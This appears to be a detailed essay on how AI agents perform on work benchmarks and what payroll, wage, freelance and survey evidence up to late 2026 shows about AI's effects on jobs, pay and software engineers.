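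An agent that scores 65% may still rarely finish a whole job. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. That rises to 14% at 82% per requirement, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Real mistakes are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a brief may get everything wrong at once. But the calculation helps explain how models can improve for years while hardly ever finishing a project, then start finishing many within a short time.

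*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

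Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. This may matter more for pay than the failures do. Epoch AI evidently expects less of contractors than of employees, but contractors are paid too, so a model that falls short of the best people in a field can still compete with others who make a living in it.

The test also tends to understate what AI can do. Epoch AI removed one task, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the scores will cover only the work people still have to do. The employees' jobs have already become slightly smaller, even though no model has passed the test.

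### GDPval and what such benchmarks leave out

Results on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark are much more favourable. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes its 1,320 tasks, which experts in 44 occupations wrote to resemble their own work. A task might be to prepare a price quotation for a medical equipment manufacturer or to compile a report on an insurance claim. Professionals take about seven hours per task on average. Other experts compare the professional's version with the AI's and choose the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%.

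The ordinary GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting. On the RLI, at a lower setting, it had an automation rate of 2.5%. The difference is due more to the work than to the setting. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit a language model. RLI projects mostly require visual or audio work and take people four times as long as GDPval tasks.

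Testers can produce almost any score through their choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against selecting fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because they think the best models matter most in a few demanding fields. Their test, GDPx, has 206 difficult tasks in areas such as chip design, law, finance and biology. Its low scores are partly due to safety filters that block some questions about biology and computer security, and to all-or-nothing grading in law and finance. APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also review, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its developers revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

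| Test | Work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations, about 7 hours each | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, about 2 hours each | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields | 19.3% (November 2026) |
| RLI | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Five categories of tasks | None to employee standard (November 2026) |

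None of these percentages measures the share of human work that AI can do. GDPval and GDPx also use different tasks and different standards of success, since a model can tie with a professional on GDPval but has to give a correct answer on GDPx.

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on the RLI, GDPval or APEX-Agents would not mean AI could take over a digital profession. In all three tests the agent gets a single set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. It cannot ask what the client meant, show a draft or respond to criticism. GDPval and the RLI supply exactly the information the task requires, whereas an employee has to find it among old files and half-finished projects. APEX-Agents includes some of that clutter, but none of the tests includes a company's strategy or the preferences of a particular boss. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change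 jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

This is a good reason not to read 74% on GDPval as three-quarters of the way to replacing office workers. But companies may still need fewer of them. A company could have one experienced employee write clear instructions for a dozen agents, and then the agents' inability to work out for themselves what the boss wants would no longer matter much. Freelancers are already closer to that arrangement, since their clients write the instructions. Brand and Burnham accept that the RLI's tidy briefs are fairly realistic for freelance work.

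People who use the models every day also disagree about how close the models are to doing whole jobs. Latent Space, a publication for software developers, used more than 20 billion tokens to try GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its testers could think of, and described it as one of the first models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Kan and colleagues ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx but called it bad at software engineering. Latent Space's testers chose tasks from their own work and knew what they wanted, so their trial is a fair test of the model as a tool for experts but a weaker test of whether it could replace them.

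### Do skilled people produce more with AI?

If models cannot do whole jobs, their effect on pay depends for now on how much they add to their users' output. Controlled trials can measure this by randomly assigning tools to people, so that the most enthusiastic or capable people do not all end up in one group.

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, with 16 experienced programmers. They supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to 2026. The misjudgement is still relevant because many claims about AI's benefits rest on people's own estimates of the time it saves.

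METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools and more programmers, and published the first results in February 2026. Returning programmers finished tasks about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, but both estimates were so uncertain that AI may have had no effect. Many programmers disliked working without AI so much that they held back tasks they might have had to do by hand, so the trial probably missed much of the work on which AI helped most. Their reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become useful, though the first trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge this.

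A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight working hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (gives an existing model further training). People with Fable needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from one generation of models to another. But the task has a clear goal and a result that can be timed, which makes it more like a contest problem than like most jobs. The trial also can't show how much faster Fable's users were than people without any AI.

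Gains in most workplaces have been smaller, mostly 15–30% in the review that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Much of that evidence concerns older models, and researchers are struggling to keep up with newer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

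### From scores to prices

The RLI comes closest to measuring an effect on prices. Mazeika and colleagues define "autoflation" as the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls if a client always uses the cheapest acceptable method:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the freelancers' prices)

If AI fails a project, autoflation treats the AI's cost as infinite, and the client pays the freelancer. Suppose ten projects cost $600 each, and an agent can do two of them for $50 apiece. The total falls from $6,000 to $4,900, an autoflation of about 18%. This assumes the client knows in advance which two will succeed. A client who tries the agent on all ten spends $500 on AI and $4,800 on freelancers for the eight failures, which saves less than 12%. Checking the ten attempts reduces the saving further. When the test launched, the freelancers'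 prices for everything the agents completed would have added up to only $6,626, even if no two agents had succeeded on the same project. Free AI could therefore have saved at most 4.6% of the total price of the test's projects.

Autoflation also holds the freelancers' prices fixed, but designers who use AI for half of each project can undercut each other even if no agent could finish a project alone. So even with a low automation rate, freelancers' earnings could fall steeply, or rise if cheaper design brings in enough new clients.

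Trials leave the same question open. If programmers become 1.8 times as fast, what happens to them depends on how much more software customers want. A trial cannot measure that demand, because its organisers choose the tasks and a few dozen participants are too few to change the price of software.

Some people can also be more exposed than an average score suggests. The agents' few early successes on the RLI were mostly in sound editing, image generation such as logos and advertisements, report writing, and code for interactive charts. Even if agents fail at 84% of projects overall, a logo designer could still be highly exposed if most of the 16% they complete are logos.

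## What has happened to jobs and pay so far?

Unlike a benchmark, payrolls, contracts and pay slips can show whether the logo designer's clients have left. Most researchers who study these records start from AI exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is already doing. They compare exposed occupations with others before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the number of accountants falls by 3% while the number of plumbers grows by 5%, the estimated effect of AI is the gap of eight percentage points. It is a big assumption that nothing else affected accountants and plumbers differently in those years, because the pandemic boom also ended, interest rates rose steeply and remote work spread.

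### Fewer beginners on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do.

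They see no mass displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), a shortfall that was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

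Employers have been hiring fewer young people, but they have not been dismissing them faster than before. Suppose a department has 100 junior analysts, of whom 30% leave or move up each year, and it has always hired 30 replacements. If it now hires 25 a year, it has 95 juniors after one year and 89 after three. Cutting hiring by a sixth therefore reduces the number of juniors by 11% over three years without anybody losing a job. The people harmed are those who would otherwise have been hired, and they do not appear in the firm's records.

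The kind of AI use also matters. Anthropic's data on how people use Claude separate requests to do a task outright from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell further in occupations where a larger share of requests were to do the task outright, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in that share. The association is less than half as strong for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. For workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly used Claude for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, but complements knowledge that comes only with practice.

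### Is AI the reason?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they describe a pattern and do not estimate AI's causal effect. The most serious difficulty is that exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. It is hard to say which estimate is better. If AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If lockdowns left recent graduates worse prepared, the adjustment is right and half the gap is unrelated to AI.

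Earlier trends are a second problem. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 or so points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so the authors doubt that the fall is only a return to normal.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute the AI explanation. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared, and employers often stop hiring when borrowing costs more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using a measure of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, and the 18-point gap did not change. But the measure is based on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on software companies. A better argument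 against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

ADP's clients may also not represent the country well. They are larger than typical firms, and the sample over-represents exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. The paper's estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, which were the source of the 13% and 16% headline figures in earlier versions, have also become more sensitive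 to technical choices. The direction of the change seems fairly secure, but 19% is probably nearer the top of the plausible range for the whole country than the middle.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

Exposure ratings show where AI might be used, but not who uses it. Denmark has better information because its statistical office asks firms about AI every year and the authorities record every wage payment monthly. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combine the two sources in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study for Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank. They compare firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industries that reported no AI use. For each firm, they estimate the employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measure how far employment has since departed from it.

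Compared with firms without AI, adopters employed about 6% fewer people than their trend implied after two years, and 11% fewer by late 2025. The whole shortfall comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below trend. A firm with 50 employees that had been growing by 4% a year would have expected to have about 56 by then, so a 15% shortfall leaves it with 48, only two fewer than it started with. Most of the shortfall is people it never hired. The number of staff with less than two years' service fell by about a quarter relative to trend. Employment was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7% in others, and the decline was sharper among young university graduates.

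Total employment at large adopters stayed on trend, but they too moved employment from exposed occupations to others. This makes the Danish result easier to reconcile with the American one, which comes from mostly large firms whose total employment also held up.

The paper does not claim that AI caused the shortfall, since a small firm that needs to save money may adopt AI and stop hiring as parts of one plan. About half the adopters told the statistical office that AI had not yet been profitable for them, so it would be surprising if it had already replaced one worker in seven. The method also extends a trend from two unusual years. If small adopters were growing exceptionally fast as the pandemic ended, they would have fallen behind that trend even without AI.

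Danish data have also produced a more reassuring result. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of workers' chatbot use to official records and found effects on earnings and hours so close to zero that they could rule out large ones. They also concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. The Danish results differ partly because of whom the researchers observed. Humlum and Vestergaard's earnings result covers people who have jobs, and their pay and hours don't change when a firm merely stops recruiting. The two teams largely agree about the wider economy. Bonin and colleagues calculate that AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the extra job losses in exposed Danish industries, because those industries contain many firms that are shrinking with or without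 AI.

### Why national statistics show so little

In October 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no clear shift in the mix of occupations with AI's arrival. The lab has examined this mix since its first report. Its researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers.

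The Yale result is good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about beginners, so it and the ADP payroll finding could both be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and in 2022 about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A 21-point gap for that 57% is only about 1% of all jobs, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes in the labour market. A test based on the mix of occupations also cannot detect a law firm replacing three trainees with one experienced lawyer, because all four count as lawyers.

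Unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, according to Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing jobs any faster. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) reports the same slowdown and finds that it is greatest among people with stable employment histories, so trouble finding work is not confined to beginners.

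In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) find no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, though this group might be expected to suffer most. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion. They did find some relation between unemployment and how far an occupation allows remote work, which is one of the rival explanations for the gap on American payrolls.

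These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed. A graduate who has never worked has no previous occupation, and so does not raise the unemployment rate of any exposed occupation. A Dallas Fed analysis attributes the decline of young people in exposed jobs mainly to fewer of them moving straight from outside the workforce into employment. Still, if most graduates whom employers turned away had found no work, Fairlie and Wu should have seen some sign of it.

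In a poll of 1,250 employed Americans reported in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% said they had moved into a role that AI created and 9% said they had won a promotion linked to it. But a poll of employed people misses those who lost a job and have not found another, and it cannot count the job offers that employers did not make because of AI.

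The American labour market as a whole improved during 2026. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reports 165,000 new jobs in October and upward revisions for the previous two months. Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026) shows that in late September, vacancies on the job site Indeed were at least as high as a year earlier for the first time in almost four years, and new claims for unemployment benefit were very low. Layoffs were few but hiring was weak, which is much worse for people trying to find a job than for those who want to keep the one they have. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be affecting the wider economy through slower hiring.

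### Has pay fallen?

Employment figures alone can't show whether intellectual work is losing value, because pay in a profession can fall even if no jobs are lost. The investment firm Apollo believes this is happening. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compare pay in 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They class an occupation as highly exposed to AI if it scores at least 0.5 on an index based on people's actual use of Claude. In these occupations, they find a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023 and no change in employment. They conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by paying people less, rather than by employing fewer of them.

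Edlich and Slok seem to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000. Their wording could also mean that annual pay rises shrank by 6.7%, from, say, 2% to 1.87%, but that would be a much smaller loss than their figures imply.

A fall of that size in about two years would be serious, but the estimate has several weaknesses. Apollo, which published the paper itself, manages money for investors, and its chief economist, Slok, comments on the economy for them almost daily. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, recounts that Slok was still arguing on 29 May that AI was creating more jobs than it destroyed. None of that makes the estimate wrong. The design is a bigger concern, because it assumes that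 pay in exposed and other occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. The payroll data show that employment in the two groups had moved apart and back together during the pandemic. If pay for cooks and cleaners was still catching up after the labour shortages of those years, pay in exposed occupations would have fallen relative to theirs even without AI.

The pattern across pay levels also fits the story badly. Edlich and Slok find that pay declined by 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, but they find no significant effect on top earners. It is hard to see why people in badly paid service jobs would accept losing nearly a quarter of their pay when they could move to similar jobs that AI hardly affects. If reasoning machines were lowering the price of reasoning, lawyers and engineers should be among the first to see their pay fall.

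The two main employment studies do not support Apollo's figure. In the ADP data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in pay trends by age or exposure. Averages can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring lower-paid beginners raises its average salary without giving anyone a rise. They therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs. This is the closest result in their data to Apollo's, but the difference was small and not specific to the young. Starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure among young recruits, and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs among older ones. The main limitation is that the data cover only base pay, so they would miss cuts to bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up much of the income in well-paid exposed occupations.

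Bonin and colleagues' records of every Danish wage payment also show no response at firms that adopted AI. This is a weaker objection to Apollo than it seems, because in a competitive market a bookkeeper's pay depends on what all employers offer. If AI lowered the going rate, firms with and without AI would both pay less, and comparing them would not reveal the fall. The same limit applies to Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workers who use chatbots with workers who do not. Collective agreements, which cover most Danish employees, further slow any change in pay. These results suggest that adopting AI does not change what a particular firm pays or worker earns, but pay for work exposed to AI may still have fallen everywhere at once.

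Other researchers have looked at the question more directly, with less precise data:

- *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the starting earnings of Americans aged 22 to 24 with those of people aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in the rest. Young recruits in exposed industries lost about 2.7% relative to the others. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 6% to a gain of less than 1%, and the figures cover only recruits who stayed long enough to count as stably employed.
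- *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), which examines how AI exposure changes the rewards for schooling and experience, finds a negative effect for workers with 16 years of schooling, roughly a bachelor's degree. The effect on the value of an extra year's experience changes sign in the course of a career, so the same technology can favour people at one stage and hurt them at another.
- *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports the largest effect. Neighbourhoods whose exposure in 2018 was one standard deviation higher had wages about 17.5% lower in 2023. But 2023 was also the first year after China's zero-COVID policy, and ChatGPT was not officially available there. A loss of that size within a year of a new technology's arrival probably has other causes, and neighbourhood averages change when people move house.

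Software engineers are a useful test because their work is highly exposed to AI. In the ADP data, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT appeared, though the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against reading this as good news. Firms may have cut mainly lower-paid beginners, leaving the better-paid ones on the payroll. Fewer young people may also have been entering the trade. These studies are consistent with a fall of a few per cent in pay for exposed work, which would matter to the people affected but would not make their skills nearly worthless.

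### Freelance work

Freelancers agree a new price with each client, so changes in the value of their work should show up in their rates sooner than in salaries. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, study 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, an online marketplace, between January 2021 and March 2026. To find out what clients consider when choosing a freelancer, they train a model that uses each freelancer's qualifications, experience, reviews and hourly rate to predict how many contracts that person will win. They then measure how much each kind of information contributes to the predictions.

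After ChatGPT's release, signals of a freelancer's skill became less useful for predicting who would be hired. In the most exposed categories, the importance of these signals fell by 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and those with strong profiles lost part of their advantage. The effects were largest at the end of the period. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation. If a novice with a chatbot writes nearly as well as a veteran, a client has less reason to pay the veteran's rate.

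The 7.8% measures how well a profile predicts demand, not a fall in anyone's income. Siddiq and Zhang saw only profiles and hourly rates from March 2026, which matters little for degrees but more for rates. They could not see closed accounts, so they may have missed the people AI hurt most. Even so, their finding is the closest in this literature to what we would expect if expertise were losing value. Earlier work they cite points the same way. In 2024, Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost work and earnings after the new tools appeared, and that top freelancers lost more than others.

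Beginners have lost ground on company payrolls, while on Upwork the people with the strongest credentials have. This may be because employers and Upwork clients are buying different things. A client on Upwork usually wants a defined piece of work, which AI helps a cheap freelancer deliver. An employer also needs someone to decide what the work should be and notice when it is wrong, so experienced staff become more useful as drafts become easier to produce.

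OpenAI's November 2026 report with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, gives a more optimistic picture of the market. It finds that demand is shifting between services, that clients are combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI sells the technology and Upwork makes money from freelance contracts, so both have reason to present AI as a source of work. The market could also shrink even while AI-related projects have larger budgets, if clients stop posting the small jobs that a chatbot can do.

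Upwork gave its investors a gloomier picture in the summer, cutting its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. It assumed "a heightened pace of AI-related automation" and no improvement in the labour market, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. A company has little reason to exaggerate bad news of this kind, and Upwork's shares fell by about 20% after hours. Changes to Google's search engine were also sending Upwork fewer new clients, so AI was not the only cause.

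The number of people looking for freelance work may be growing at the same time. In a survey of 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers, Upwork (2026) found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. Such a large rise may partly reflect how the company chose its respondents. If any of it is real, more people are competing on a platform that expects to earn less than it had planned, and some of them may be freelancing because they couldn't get a permanent job.

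### Labour's share of national income

In December 2026 the International Business Times reported that employees' pay and benefits had made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929, the earliest year on record. The figure is weak evidence of AI's effect on anyone's pay, although it is striking and fits the expectation that machines will take over from workers.

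Labour's share began falling long before reasoning models existed. The official series that Autor and Kausik cite, which measures the share differently, fell by more than nine points between 1987 and 2019. Pay can rise even while labour's share falls.

AI may also have lowered labour's share of income without doing any office worker's job, because heavy spending on data centres brings large profits to the firms that supply chips and computing. Growing market power and higher profits in other industries would also lower labour's share. If automation were the cause, the share should fall most in the industries where AI does most of the work, but a single national figure cannot show whether it did.

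### What a loss of value would look like

If intellectual labour were losing its value, employers would probably leave posts empty before cutting salaries, because they dislike cutting the pay of people they want to keep. They would then be likely to offer less to new recruits, and only later to dismiss experienced staff or freeze their pay. The evidence up to late 2026 matches the start of that sequence much better than the rest.

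| Expected result | What has appeared |
|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer beginners for exposed work | Yes, on American payrolls and at small Danish firms, though AI's part in it is uncertain |
| People from exposed occupations take longer to find a job | Yes, according to Kaymak and to Borovičková and Macaluso |
| Clients pay less attention to skill and more to price | A modest shift on Upwork |
| New recruits receive lower offers | No clear fall in the United States |
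| Experienced staff lose jobs or pay | No employment gap, and at most slightly slower growth in base pay |
| Exposed occupations shrink as a whole | No, only somewhat slower growth |

Weak hiring of beginners would also be the first sign of a future in which AI makes experienced people more productive and their judgement more valuable. So far, employment among workers in their late thirties and forties fits that account better. If employers began to offer experienced recruits less than they offered their predecessors, that would suggest AI was instead reducing the value of experienced people's work. In the ADP data, real starting pay for older recruits has risen slightly faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere.

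All of this evidence is older than the current models. The payroll data stop in June 2026, and Apollo's and the Danish data stop in 2025. Employers also react slowly. The Danish adopters took almost three years to fall 11% behind their expected path. Only 15% of the firms surveyed used AI in 2023, compared with 43% in 2025. If AI caused this shortfall and the later adopters behave like the early ones, most of the effect on hiring in Denmark has yet to appear in any statistics.

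## How have software engineers reacted?

Experienced software engineers have mostly kept their jobs and pay so far, so their reactions are more about what they expect and how their daily work has changed. The unease began before reasoning models existed. In *74% of software developers are planning to upskill in AI-assisted coding*, Alsop (2023) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 developers surveyed felt that AI threatened the value of their skills. Pluralsight, the training company that ran the survey, called this feeling "AI Skill Threat".

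### Amplified, shaken or both?

*How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), published on 7 July, is one of the most detailed surveys of the industry's mood. Noam Segal, a technology industry researcher, and Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter for people who develop software products, asked respondents how working with AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals. There were 6,000 respondents, according to ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6000 tech pros isn't losing their jobs* (2026), including designers, product managers and founders as well as engineers.

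Among respondents, 49% chose "Amplified (I can do more, and better)". Another 27% said their role was changing but not clearly for better or worse, 14% felt destabilised, 5% felt diminished and 3% saw no change. Fewer than one in five felt destabilised or diminished, so the figures don't support Segal and Rachitsky's conclusion that the workforce is splitting into one half that feels stronger and another that feels shaken. About 77% picked at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI, and one respondent wrote of being "Amplified and destabilized at the same time".

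People at the two extremes, those who felt amplified and those who felt diminished, differed widely in career optimism. The amplified group scored about 1.55 standard deviations higher. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average amplified person was more optimistic than about 94% of the diminished group. People's answers to this question also predicted their optimism better than role, seniority and company size combined. But the question partly measures optimism itself, because someone who chooses "I feel less essential or less valuable" is unlikely to be optimistic about their career.

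Respondents worried more about overwork than about replacement. Asked how AI might affect their careers, 51% feared having to do more for the same pay, 46% an unsustainable pace and 41% a fall in the quality of their work. Only 22% feared losing their job to AI. The share with significant burnout had risen from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year, although 82% said AI made them at least moderately better at their jobs. When they explained this improvement in their own words, they mostly described doing more work and doing it faster. In October, *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds* (Constantin, 2026) reported a similar complaint from respondents to a technology conference's survey.

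The fear of more work for the same pay makes economic sense. If the price of each piece of work falls as fast as AI speeds developers up, they have to sustain the faster pace to earn the same income. One respondent said that repetitive tasks used to provide some rest, and that doing only creative or strategic work for eight hours a day is unrealistic.

Segal and Rachitsky also write that 53% would steer a newcomer away from their own role. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend it to a friend starting out. Such questions are usually scored so that anyone who answers 6 or less counts as a critic, so some of the 53% may only have been lukewarm. Still, a third of those who were optimistic about their own careers would not recommend the field. One said "AI can augment what I've built" but did not expect to be able to hire and mentor new product managers. That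 fits the payroll evidence, in which beginners have lost ground but senior workers have not.

### What other surveys add

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is much larger and focuses on people who write software. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries over seven weeks in the summer. Of the 14,428 people who rated their attitude to AI tools, 62% were favourable and 22% unfavourable. Yet only 22% of those who answered a question about job satisfaction were happy at work, while 33% were unhappy and the rest "complacent". Among daily users of AI tools, 71% were favourable, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but people who like AI probably use it more, so this doesn't show that using it makes people like it.

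Stack Overflow also reports that the share of respondents with some trust in AI's output rose from 31% to 87% in a year. The answer options probably explain much of the increase. More than half of the 87% trust the output when they can easily verify it, which is closer to checking than to trusting. Only 7% trust AI with important decisions at work.

Developers are gloomier about their careers. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in Britain, the United States, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands by Adaptavist, a British software consultancy. Nearly half thought AI was making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten said it was already harming their own progress. They complained of too few chances to learn by doing, and of a "verification tax", the time they lose to checking.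 Hale (2026), in *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'*, published the same day and apparently about the same survey, emphasises junior developers' fears for their long-term careers. Those fears seem reasonable, because if experience protects senior staff, juniors who rarely work through a difficult bug themselves may never gain that protection.

A survey of European IT professionals by the job board DevITJobs found more optimism. Salivio (2026), in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, reports that 82% of respondents still think learning to code is worthwhile. This is compatible with the 53% in Segal and Rachitsky's survey, because a person can consider a skill useful and still doubt that a beginner could make a career of it. People who use a job board for programmers may be more committed to the trade than average, and the company that runs the board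 benefits when they stay in the profession.

The most negative answers come from a survey of 373 tech workers by TechEquity, a research and advocacy group in Oakland, and What We Will, a workers' organisation. KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents said AI had increased stress at work. Among those with jobs, 76% were concerned about AI's impact on job security.

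### Why the answers differ so much

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 64% of developers said AI was not a threat to their jobs, down from 68% a year earlier, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Compared with the later results, this shows how much the apparent level of fear depends on the question:

| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 (Tech Brew) | AI is not a threat to my job | 64% |
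| Segal and Rachitsky, July 2026 | Worried about losing my job to AI | 22% |
| Segal and Rachitsky, July 2026 | At least moderately worried about a layoff in the next year | 41% |
| Adaptavist, November 2026 (Woollacott) | AI is already harming my career progress | About 30% |
| TechEquity, December 2026 (KQED) | Concerned about AI's impact on job security | 76% |

The 22% and the 41% come from the same survey, so many tech workers fear a layoff without expecting AI to be the cause. Segal and Rachitsky found almost no correlation (0.05) between workers saying AI was replacing parts of their job and worrying about a layoff. This may be because losing tasks has rarely meant losing a job so far, at least for experienced staff. The 76% figure comes from a broader question. An engineer who feels safe could still be concerned about job security for colleagues or the industry.

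How organisers recruit people matters at least as much. What We Will began as a response to mass layoffs, and it tells tech workers on its online form that their answers could support "pro-labor legislative campaigns". People who have suffered from AI have more reason to fill in such a form than people who are content. Their accounts may still be true, but 76% is a poor estimate for the whole industry.

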